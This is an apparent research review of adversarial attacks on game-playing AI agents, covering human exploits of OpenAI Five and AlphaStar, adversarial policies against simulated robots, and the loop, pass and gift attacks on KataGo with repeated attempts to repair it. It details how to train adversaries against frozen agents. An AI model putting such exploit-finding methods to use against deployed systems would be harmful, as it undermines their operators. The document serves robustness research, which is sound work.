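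Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody in Arena had found the kind of easy-to-execute exploit that hand-written bots have. The results mostly support him. The first human win came after 459 games, from Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. The 115 players who shared in at least one win had an average rating of 6,500. OpenAI put 5,000 at about the 95th percentile, so these were very good players.

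Sharing advice doesn't seem to have helped the average team much either. When Vice published its article, human teams had won nine games out of 1,932, or 0.47%, and no team had won twice in a row. They won 33 of the remaining 5,325. The team with the long streak won at least nine of those, and without its games the later win rate is about 0.44%. Weaker teams may have joined later, which could hide some improvement. But if a simple trick had spread through the forums, the win rate should have jumped.

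The ten-game streak is good evidence of a repeatable weakness. OG, a world champion team, lost both its games while trying to exploit the agent, but the team behind the streak won by avoiding the fights the agent was best at. The streak probably came from skilled players using a plan that suited them and didn't suit their opponent. Measuring how much the plan contributed would require a record of the same team playing normally, and GamesBeat doesn't report how many games the team lost before settling on the plan.

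OpenAI had already announced that Arena would be the agent's last competitive event, so the players who found these weaknesses had no repaired version to test. Between May and June 2019, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its code. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Rerun was therefore much stronger, but these games didn't test whether it could stop the ten-win team's plan, because OpenAI Five didn't play that way.

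### MaNa's live win over AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, learned first from human games and then in a league of competing agents. In December 2018 it beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0, but MaNa won a single live game against a new version on 24 January 2019. The earlier agents could see every visible part of the map at once. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the new one had to move a camera around as a person does and had trained for only seven days.

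The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision* describes the trick MaNa used to beat AlphaStar. AlphaStar's large army was on its way to MaNa's base when MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, a manoeuvre StarCraft players call a drop, and began doing minor damage. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them. MaNa flew his units away when the army arrived and brought them back when it set off again. He kept doing this until his own army was large enough to win.

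AlphaStar could have left a few units at home, built some defences, or ignored the drop and attacked. Its failure to do any of these looks like a specific flaw, since it kept overreacting to the same small threat. But this repetition within one game shows only that MaNa could trigger the response several times in that position. It doesn't show how often he would have beaten this version, since even a player who normally won only one game in five could have won this one.

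The December games don't provide the missing evidence. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) explains that MaNa and another professional, TLO, faced 11 different agents in their 11 games. MaNa therefore never met the same agent twice and could not test whether a trick worked reliably. The Arena players could repeat a plan against the same agent as often as they liked.

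Korzekwa considered three reasons for the loss. Controlling the camera may have been too difficult for the agent, the agent may have needed more training, or AlphaStar may have had easily exploitable flaws all along and MaNa had now learned to exploit them. He thought the first two mattered most. The earlier agents had controlled units in different parts of the map at once to great effect, while the new one seemed to divide its army less readily, perhaps because it couldn't view distant places at once. Shamus Young, a columnist at The Escapist, doubted that the camera was to blame and thought AlphaStar had tended to move its units as one group in the earlier matches too.

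DeepMind's internal leaderboard gives Young some support, since an agent with the camera was rated almost as strong as one without it. But the ratings would hardly reflect a weakness against drops if other agents in the league seldom used them. A direct test would have been for MaNa to repeat the drops against equally trained agents with and without the camera.

A later version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top level of StarCraft II's online ladder, and ranked above 99.8% of European players. Its ladder games were a good test of its strength, but they gave people little chance to look for its weaknesses. According to PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft*, AlphaStar played anonymously, and DeepMind kept changing its usernames after players started to recognise it. A player who suspected that drops would work could not choose AlphaStar as an opponent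 and try them again, so its high rank does not show whether DeepMind had fixed the problem.

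## Training an adversary against a frozen agent: the attacks on Go programs

The people who beat OpenAI Five and AlphaStar found their tricks by hand, in a limited number of games. A learning program can play a frozen agent millions of times and search for weaknesses without human guidance. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues turned this approach into a general method in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They used the term "adversarial policy" for a strategy trained to make one target fail using only legal moves.

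### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that control simulated robots, which other researchers had trained through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In one contest, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. In another, a robot takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper. In a third, two sumo wrestlers each try to stay standing until the other falls.

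When two agents learn at once, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. Freezing one of them removes this difficulty. Suppose the frozen target takes action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(b\mid s)$, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ when the attacker takes action $a$. From the attacker's side, the chance of reaching $s'$ is then

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

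(Robots choose from a continuous range of actions, so an integral replaces the sum.) Since $\pi$ never changes, $P$ doesn't either, and the target becomes part of the environment, like gravity or friction. The attacker then faces an ordinary single-player reinforcement learning problem, whose best solution is a best response to the target. Training may not reach that solution, so a trained adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on a best response's win rate.

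The attacker only needs to play games and see what happens; it doesn't need to know $\pi$ or $T$. Gleave and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm and rewarded the adversary only for winning. They trained it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the target's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

The adversary trained for You Shall Not Pass drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of contests, while a normal blocker won 47%. In sumo, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of contests. Against two other targets, it won only 62% and 45%, less than normal opponents did.

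To test whether observing the adversary made the runner fall, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, false reading of its opponent's position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner makes the runner do worse, but hiding the adversary makes the runner almost unbeatable. The adversary therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes, not by physically blocking it. Strange behavior alone doesn't explain the result, because robots that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time in this contest and in sumo. They did, however, win 30% to 50% of penalty contests.

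The attack did poorly against four-legged sumo robots. Gleave and colleagues suggested that these targets were safer because the adversary controls fewer of their inputs, 15 instead of 24. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

### Attacks that need more than legal moves

Other attacks on game-playing agents give the attacker powers that an ordinary opponent lacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang and colleagues made small changes to the inputs of agents playing Atari video games. Agents trained with each of the three learning algorithms tested were vulnerable. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), Kujur let an attacker remove some of an agent's legal actions before the agent chose one. In Leduc hold'em, this lowered the agent's average result from −0.10 to −2.57 per hand, while removing actions at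 random lowered it to −1.17.

These attacks matter if someone can tamper with the agent's sensors or software. Unlike an adversarial policy, which makes only legal moves, they don't show that the agent would lose to an opponent who follows the rules of the game.

Lan and colleagues (2022) made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board. The researchers who later attacked KataGo with legal moves objected that an attacker who could force an opponent's moves could win more easily, for example by making the opponent resign.

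### How the attack on KataGo worked

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) adapted the robot method to Go. Go is harder because the Go program KataGo looks ahead before it moves, and a beginner playing at random has almost no chance of beating it.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a policy (a set of probabilities for the next move) and a value (an estimate of who will win). KataGo then uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible sequences of moves. The number of positions it examines before each move is its number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play. With no search, KataGo plays directly from the policy, at about the level of a top-100 European player.

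Wang and colleagues needed to run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but they did not use the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this access, and KataGo is free to download.

The adversary trained by playing against the frozen KataGo, and it learned only from positions where it was its own turn to move. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues started with a randomly initialized network, partly to encourage the adversary to explore odd strategies.

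The biggest change was to the search. Ordinary tree search repeatedly walks down a tree of possible games. When it is the searching player's turn in position $x$, the search follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c\mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result of the positions examined after that move, $\hat\pi(c\mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives it, $S$ is the number of positions examined so far, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for options with few trials, as in the UCB rule that bots use to choose openings. On the opponent's turn, ordinary search applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view, so it models the opponent as judging positions the way the searching player does.

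The adversary's search instead picks KataGo's replies at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's own policy. Suppose a trap works unless KataGo plays one particular reply, which its policy gives a 5% chance. If ordinary search identifies that reply as the best one, it will soon concentrate on it and rate the trap as a failure. The adversary's search picks the reply only 5% of the time, so it rates the trap as about 95% likely to work.

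This model is accurate for KataGo without search but underestimates KataGo with search. A more accurate version runs a copy of KataGo's search for every reply, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the faster version, and found evidence that the adversary lost some games because of it. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of these it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. The more accurate search found the winning move in all five positions, although the number of visits it had to simulate for KataGo ranged from 10 to 100,000.

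### Easier opponents first

An adversary that started as a random network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little from the losses. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early checkpoint (a copy of KataGo's network saved during training) and switched to a later one each time the adversary won more than half its games. For their main attack, they used 11 checkpoints without search, ending with the strongest network that had a reliable rating. They then raised that network's visits in stages from 2 to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance from most of these stages. The adversary also learned to predict who would own each point of the board, which helped it learn from games it lost.

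Training KataGo took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days of computing on one V100, an Nvidia processor. Training the main adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, or 14.0% as much. Wang and colleagues describe the share as under 14%, and the true share may well be lower because the figure for KataGo is a minimum. The attack still took a lot of computing, equivalent to about six years on a single V100.

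The adversary trained on far fewer games than KataGo, about 1 million compared with 57 million, though each game took a lot of computation because KataGo had to search deeply in the later stages of training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary's network was much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network it attacked, and needed about 1/48 as much calculation per position.

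### The pass attack and the argument over scoring

The first adversary took 20.4 processor-days to train, 0.13% of the total for KataGo. It secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and leaves a few stray stones in KataGo's area. Then it passes. KataGo appears to be far ahead and passes too, which ends the game.

Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the stray stones stop KataGo from scoring most of the empty space around them, while the adversary's corner counts in full. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, KataGo's predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86 points.

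Some Go players said this was not a real win, because two people would remove the stray stones as dead and KataGo would win easily. Others suspected that KataGo passed because its developers had set it up to do so as a courtesy to human opponents.

Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo does have such settings but they had switched them off. KataGo trained under a variety of rules, with the rules for each game given to the network as input, and the rules in these games were at least as common as any others. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that they made up a few percent of its training data, or as much as 20% if rules that differ only in ways that wouldn't affect this attack are included. The games also used a modified form of Tromp-Taylor, which removed stray stones from territory that its owner could not lose even by passing every turn, but KataGo had stopped playing before its area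 was that secure.

The critics are right that the trick wouldn't work in a normal game against a person. Still, the failure is real, because KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and that its network received as part of its input. A better reason to discount the attack is that a little search by KataGo stops it. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. With the more accurate search, the adversary won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

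Wang and colleagues also tested simple strategies that take only a few lines of code. The best of them, which plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible, won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. It usually won because of the 6.5 points that White gets for moving second. KataGo needed only four visits per move to counter it. An older KataGo checkpoint without search lost every game to this strategy.

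To block the pass attack, Wang and colleagues added a rule that KataGo could pass only when all its legal moves were inside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The researchers trained a second adversary against this defended version.

### The cyclic attack, move by move

The second adversary found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to connect its stones in a large loop, surrounds the loop from the outside and captures it. KataGo seems to treat these loops as safe even when they are running out of liberties (the empty points next to a group).

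A strong Go player on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits.

- *Moves 1 to 9.* The adversary plays a poor opening. KataGo already puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
- *Move 20.* The adversary begins to build a small group of stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere the adversary stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
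- *Move 74.* KataGo's stones have spread around the small group, and the adversary starts to surround them in turn. This takes more than 100 moves. KataGo's stones end up as a loop, with enemy stones both inside and outside it.
- *Move 189.* This is the turning point. Until then, KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move and won by a huge margin. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move.
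- *The last 109 moves.* KataGo plays on, but it has no way to recover.

In most of these games, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the loop dies, often until one move before. The adversary depends heavily on the trap, as the final scores show. In the sample games on the website's *Cyclic attack* page, it won by between 89.5 and 167.5 points when KataGo used 10 million visits. When the trap failed, it lost by 127.5 points in one game and 282.5 in another.

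About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was winning when KataGo played without search by capturing large groups, mostly not loops, that were short of liberties. It then switched to capturing loops, but did not consistently beat KataGo with 4,096 visits until training was almost over.

### Win rates against more search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
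|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Defended | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Defended | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original KataGo show that the rule about passing didn't cause the weakness. But the rule does create a separate one. Another adversary, which started from a copy of an early KataGo network, learned to set up positions where the right move is to pass. The defended version had to play a harmful move instead, and lost. The same adversary lost to the original KataGo.

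Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human player at a little over 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary played only 50 games at that setting, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The researchers also had to split KataGo's search across 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time, which tends to weaken it for a given number of visits. Even so, the adversary won far more often than any ordinary opponent could expect to.

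More search does help KataGo. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with its original 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000 visits.

The adversary partly made up for this by setting longer traps. In 25 games that KataGo lost with relatively little search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after its last chance to escape, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 games that it lost with 10 million visits. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five. Search depends on the network both to suggest moves and to evaluate the resulting positions, so if the network rates a loop as safe, few visits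 go to moves that attack it.

The adversary did no better with more than 600 search visits than with 600, which suggests that it doesn't win by reading further ahead than KataGo.

### Losing to beginners

Tony Wang, a member of the team and a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, which is evidence that it had not simply become very good at Go. He also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time, according to the website's *Human games* page. Four games is a small sample, and the adversaries' search was at a disadvantage because it modeled Wang's replies as KataGo's.

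The team ran the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Amateurs therefore beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top hypothesis suggests that such cycles should be rare around very strong players, but this one includes KataGo, which outplays professionals.

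General strength didn't protect KataGo's later versions either. The finished adversary did well against a fairly strong older checkpoint but badly against a very early, weak one. The team's expert studied an earlier form of the attack and suspected that the weak checkpoint was no better at detecting the danger. Like many human beginners, it made a lot of unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, and some happened to save its large group.

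### Transfer to other Go programs

Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, without further training, against two other very strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. In its search, the adversary still modeled its opponent's replies on KataGo's.

These win rates are low, but they are good evidence that both programs share the weakness. Tony Wang said in an online discussion that the adversary used the loop trick in the games it won, and a 17 kyu player would normally have no chance of winning. He also pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, high enough for the top 250. The wins are much weaker evidence of how serious the weakness is, because a low rate could mean either that these programs handle loops better than KataGo or that the adversary was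 too closely fitted to KataGo's habits.

### A person carries out the attack

Games by a human player suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the difference. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the loop trick himself, with no computer help during play. These are his results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
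| JBXKata005 | Bot starts with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | Won at every handicap |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won |

Pelrine won two-thirds of his nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, while the adversary had won 6.1% of its games against the same program. Nine games is a small sample, and the conditions differed, since Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move against the adversary. But the gap is so large that the adversary's low score probably understates Leela Zero's weakness. The two wins at 100,000 visits are examples and don't establish a win rate.

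JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. Its owner and its custom version of KataGo had no connection with the team. In the one game Pelrine lost to it, he captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

The handicap games are the best evidence that the plan mattered more than Pelrine's skill. A top human player with nine extra stones would almost certainly beat anyone. Pelrine is a strong amateur, and ordinary skill would not let him give a nine-stone handicap to a bot that outplays professionals and still win. In the games against OpenAI Five, by contrast, the winning players' skill could have explained their wins.

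Other people have since used the trick against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Pelrine also learned a later variation and used it to beat a repaired KataGo, as the website's page on *Adversarial policies in Go* describes.

### The adversary and the recipe

In the strategy Pelrine learned from the adversary, the player builds a small group, lets the program surround it, and then surrounds the program's stones in turn. The player must make the capture certain before the program reacts, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

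The trained adversary chooses each move using its network and a search of KataGo's likely replies. The recipe is a person's description of what usually results, not a set of steps the adversary follows. The adversary is still a fixed strategy because it doesn't change between games. The recipe is fixed more loosely, because only its goals are set in advance and the player chooses the moves.

A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an online post about the research, noticed that human players who reach a winning position almost always shut off every escape, in case the program starts to defend. The adversary, by contrast, often leaves escapes open, because its model of KataGo predicts that KataGo won't use them. It sometimes loses the game as a result. The team's expert examined ten of its losses and found that in four, the adversary could have captured the loop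 immediately or on its next turn, but gave KataGo time to save the stones.

The same commenter thought that most people are much less reliable than the adversary at setting up the loop, because they haven't practised keeping each bot from accidentally interfering. Pelrine's results show what an expert can do with the recipe, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often a beginner would win.

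### Why KataGo misjudges loops

Wu suggested an explanation based on how information moves through KataGo's network. Each layer passes information between nearby points on the board, which lets the network add up the liberties of an ordinary chain of stones. In a loop, the information can travel round and return to where it started. If the network has no way to detect that it has already counted those liberties, it will count them again and rate the group as very safe.

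The best evidence that the loop itself matters comes from pairs of nearly identical positions. Pelrine and his colleagues changed one or two stones to break the loop without changing which groups were alive or dead or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, so it is hard to attribute the mistake to the size of the group or to how unusual the rest of the board looks.

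They also compared activity inside the network for these pairs. The biggest differences appeared in two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26, where a channel is one set of values covering the whole board. The same channels stood out when they compared the original KataGo with a version that had trained on loop positions. When they moved a stone without affecting a loop that was already broken, these channels showed no unusual change.

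These channels clearly respond to loops, but they may not cause the error. The original and retrained networks begin to differ around layer 21, so layer 26 may only reflect a problem that starts earlier. Wang and colleagues proposed altering the channels directly, which would be a better test of cause. The comparisons also don't show that the network counts the same liberties twice. A network that had learned a rule of thumb such as "loops are safe" could show the same pattern.

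A lack of training examples probably contributes. Loops like these are very rare in normal play, so self-play would have given KataGo few chances to learn that they can die. This explains why the mistake could survive so much training, but not why the network made it in the first place.

KataGo's convolutional network can't be the whole explanation for its vulnerability. Each layer of such a network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. But the same researchers later trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which doesn't have this restriction, and it was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack, according to the website's overview of *Adversarial policies in Go*.

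Loops may also be the worst case of a broader problem with large groups. Before the adversary learned to capture loops, it beat a version of KataGo that played without search by capturing other large groups that were short of liberties. Go programs had occasionally made this kind of mistake, and KataGo's developers had tried to prevent it by giving the network each group's liberty count as an input. KataGo therefore receives the correct count for a loop but still treats the loop as safe.

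## Repairing an exploited agent and attacking it again

Without knowing why the network misjudged loops, KataGo's developer could still try to repair it by training it on positions in which loops die. The easiest way to check such a repair is to run the old attack again, but the old adversary is a fixed strategy, so a network trained against it will usually learn to beat it. A harder test, needed if the agent will face new opponents, is to freeze the repaired agent and train a new adversary against it.

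*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to three repairs. The first trained KataGo on hand-made positions from the attack, the second put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and the third was a Go program built around a different kind of neural network. Each repair nearly stopped the original cyclic attack, but each repaired program lost to a new adversary.

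| Repaired program | Earlier attack's win rate | New adversary | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 0% | Gift attack, which uses no loop | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| Same network | 0% | Loop attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 | Attack with a larger loop | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
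| Nine rounds of retraining | About 3% at 300 | Ninth adversary in the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Same network | About 3% at 300 | "Atari" loop attack | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Same network | About 3% at 300 | "Stalling" loop attack | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 | Loop attack | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The visit counts are for the target, and every adversary used 600 visits. The compute figures include training for any older adversary that the new one started from.

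### Training on positions from the attack

In December 2022, David Wu began launching 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo played both sides from there, so its training data included loops of stones being captured. As online players found other kinds of loop, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. But by May 2023, KataGo was winning 1,882 of 2,000 games against it without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games when that network used 4,096 visits.

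Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise with the strongest network of December 2023, which had trained on such positions for a year. Their new loop adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the loop. They suspected the repair had left fewer attacks that worked, so an adversary had to specialise.

Tseng and colleagues told Wu about their attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to KataGo's training. By May, the loop adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. They then trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network for another 293 V100 days, this time against the May 2024 network. It learned to make larger loops and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training it.

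Those 293 days are about 0.7% of the 41,511 V100 days used to train the May 2024 network. The table's 9% is a fairer estimate of the compute needed to start from scratch, but a real attacker could download an old adversary and need only enough compute to update it.

A person could also exploit the repaired network, though with more difficulty than before. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how Pelrine learned both loop attacks and used them against the December 2023 network. He failed more than 20 times with the first attack before winning a game at 512 visits, but only twice with the larger loop before winning at 4,096 visits.

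### The gift attack

The other adversary that beat the December 2023 network did not use loops. Tseng and colleagues trained it from an early copy of the original adversary, saved before it learned to capture loops, to encourage a different strategy.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo has one stone in a space that the adversary surrounds, and needlessly adds a second next to it. The adversary then places a stone that captures both. Normally KataGo could capture that stone immediately and lose little. But this would recreate the board as it stood before KataGo added its second stone, and the rules of these games forbid repeating a position (positional superko). KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary uses its next move to complete a second eye, which brings a dead group back to life.

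In one sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm, and kept making similar offers. One at move 344 revived one of the adversary's dead groups. At move 366, KataGo made the same mistake on the left side of the board and lost the game as a result.

KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, so it had the information it needed. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, he pointed out that the rule almost never affects the right move, and that the same shape often occurs in ordinary games where the gift is harmless. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from those games.

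The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search can find it much more easily than it can spot a doomed loop, and the attack does poorly when KataGo uses many visits. Pelrine won with it when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the positions, but KataGo didn't make the mistake.

Wu found that older networks also misjudged these positions, so the weakness probably predates the loop repair. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

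### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu had to wait for someone to find each new attack before he could train against it. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process by training KataGo and an adversary in turns, starting with the original KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. They trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving, then froze it and trained the adversary against the new version.

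KataGo played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the other 82% against itself. In preliminary tests, when ordinary self-play supplied 80% or less of the training data, KataGo often became much weaker at normal Go. When it supplied 95% or more, KataGo learned to stop the attack more slowly. (The games against the adversary produce half as much data each, so the mixture they chose was about 90% self-play.)

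| Round | Retraining KataGo (V100 days) | Training the adversary (V100 days) | Most visits KataGo used in the adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. For a while, the attacks seemed to become harder to find, as they should have if KataGo had been running out of exploitable loops. The adversaries in rounds 1 and 2 advanced to playing against KataGo at 1,024 visits, while those in rounds 5 to 8 never advanced past 64 visits.

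The ninth adversary beat the ninth repaired network and every earlier one at 4,096 visits, including the three that had given previous adversaries the most trouble. Those three were apparently no more robust than the others. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the earlier adversaries had got stuck improving the first attack that partly worked. During round 9, they also brought the training settings closer to those used for testing, which may have helped.

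The ninth adversary had trained against all nine versions of KataGo in turn, which an outside attacker's adversary might not have done. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that never played the intermediate versions. The project's page on *Iterated adversarial training* explains both attacks. The first adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture ("in atari"). It gets KataGo to build a long loop held together by pairs of stones with a gap between them, then threatens to split one of the pairs. KataGo fills the gap, which uses up its own liberties, when it could have captured stones instead. The second adversary passes on its first few turns and then builds a fairly conventional trap.

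Both adversaries did well at 512 visits but won at most 5% of games at 4,096. With only these two tests, the repaired network would have looked safe at high visits, yet the ninth adversary wins 42% of games even at 65,536. Failure to find an attack is weak evidence of robustness when the result depends this much on where the adversary started.

The repair gave KataGo partial protection. The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the repaired version at 4,096 visits, well below the 97% that the original attack won against the original KataGo. But the repaired version was also weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, a gap of about 107 Elo points. The repaired version was still far stronger than any human player.

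### Replacing the convolutional network

The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether the weakness arose because the convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets every patch draw on every other patch within a single layer.

Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. They began with a 4-layer network and moved to 8 and then 16 layers as the smaller networks stopped improving quickly. Training took 563 V100 days, a small fraction of the compute used for KataGo. They estimated that with 32,768 visits the agent played at about the level of the best professionals, and with 65,536 slightly above any human.

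The vision transformer program won two of three games against professionals. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, it lost to Ryan Li after misplaying the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that has also been difficult for other Go programs. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch, and the program won.

The original adversary, with no extra training, still won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits, even though the transformer shared neither KataGo's architecture nor its training games. After more training, an adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. The extra training took 409 V100 days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer, and adding the original adversary's training gives the 467% in the table. These percentages are weak evidence of how hard transformers are to attack, because this one was trained so briefly.

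The transformer's vulnerability makes it hard to attribute the weakness to convolution. Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings as a control, and it was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer. In both networks the weakness appeared early and grew worse as they became stronger at Go. The transformer misjudged a loop even on an 11-by-11 board, where distances are much shorter, though a deeper one might do better.

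A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers looks more promising, though it faced a weaker test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two kinds of layer and trained the network on a million human games. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the cyclic attack's estimated chance of success was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network with the same training. The mixed network also played better Go. But the test used the old attack, and KataGo's December 2023 network had reduced that attack's success to zero and still lost to new ones.

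### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an attack on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, or a test that failed to find one. The program has changed a lot since May 2024. On 29 July 2026, KataGo's training website announced a version that supports transformer networks, and on 25 August the project began switching its self-play to them. The project describes these networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, and one of them now has the highest reliable rating. But that rating comes from games against other KataGo networks, so it would hardly reflect a weakness they all share.

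Existing tests give some reason to expect a new loop attack to work. The May 2024 network lost after about 17 months of training on loop positions, and the earlier transformer lost too. But this is only a guess, because the new networks have a different design and much more training than that transformer. Running the same attack method against the current network would test it directly. Tseng and colleagues did not test even the larger networks that KataGo started releasing in May 2024, because that would have required adapting their software.

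### Why training on one loop does not fix the others

In the same online comment, Wu listed some ways loops can differ. A loop may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the groups outside may have few or many liberties. These features combine into an enormous number of situations. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but they are common in self-play, while loops are rare. An adversary needs to find only one combination that the network misjudges, and once it starts winning, further training does little to push it towards others.

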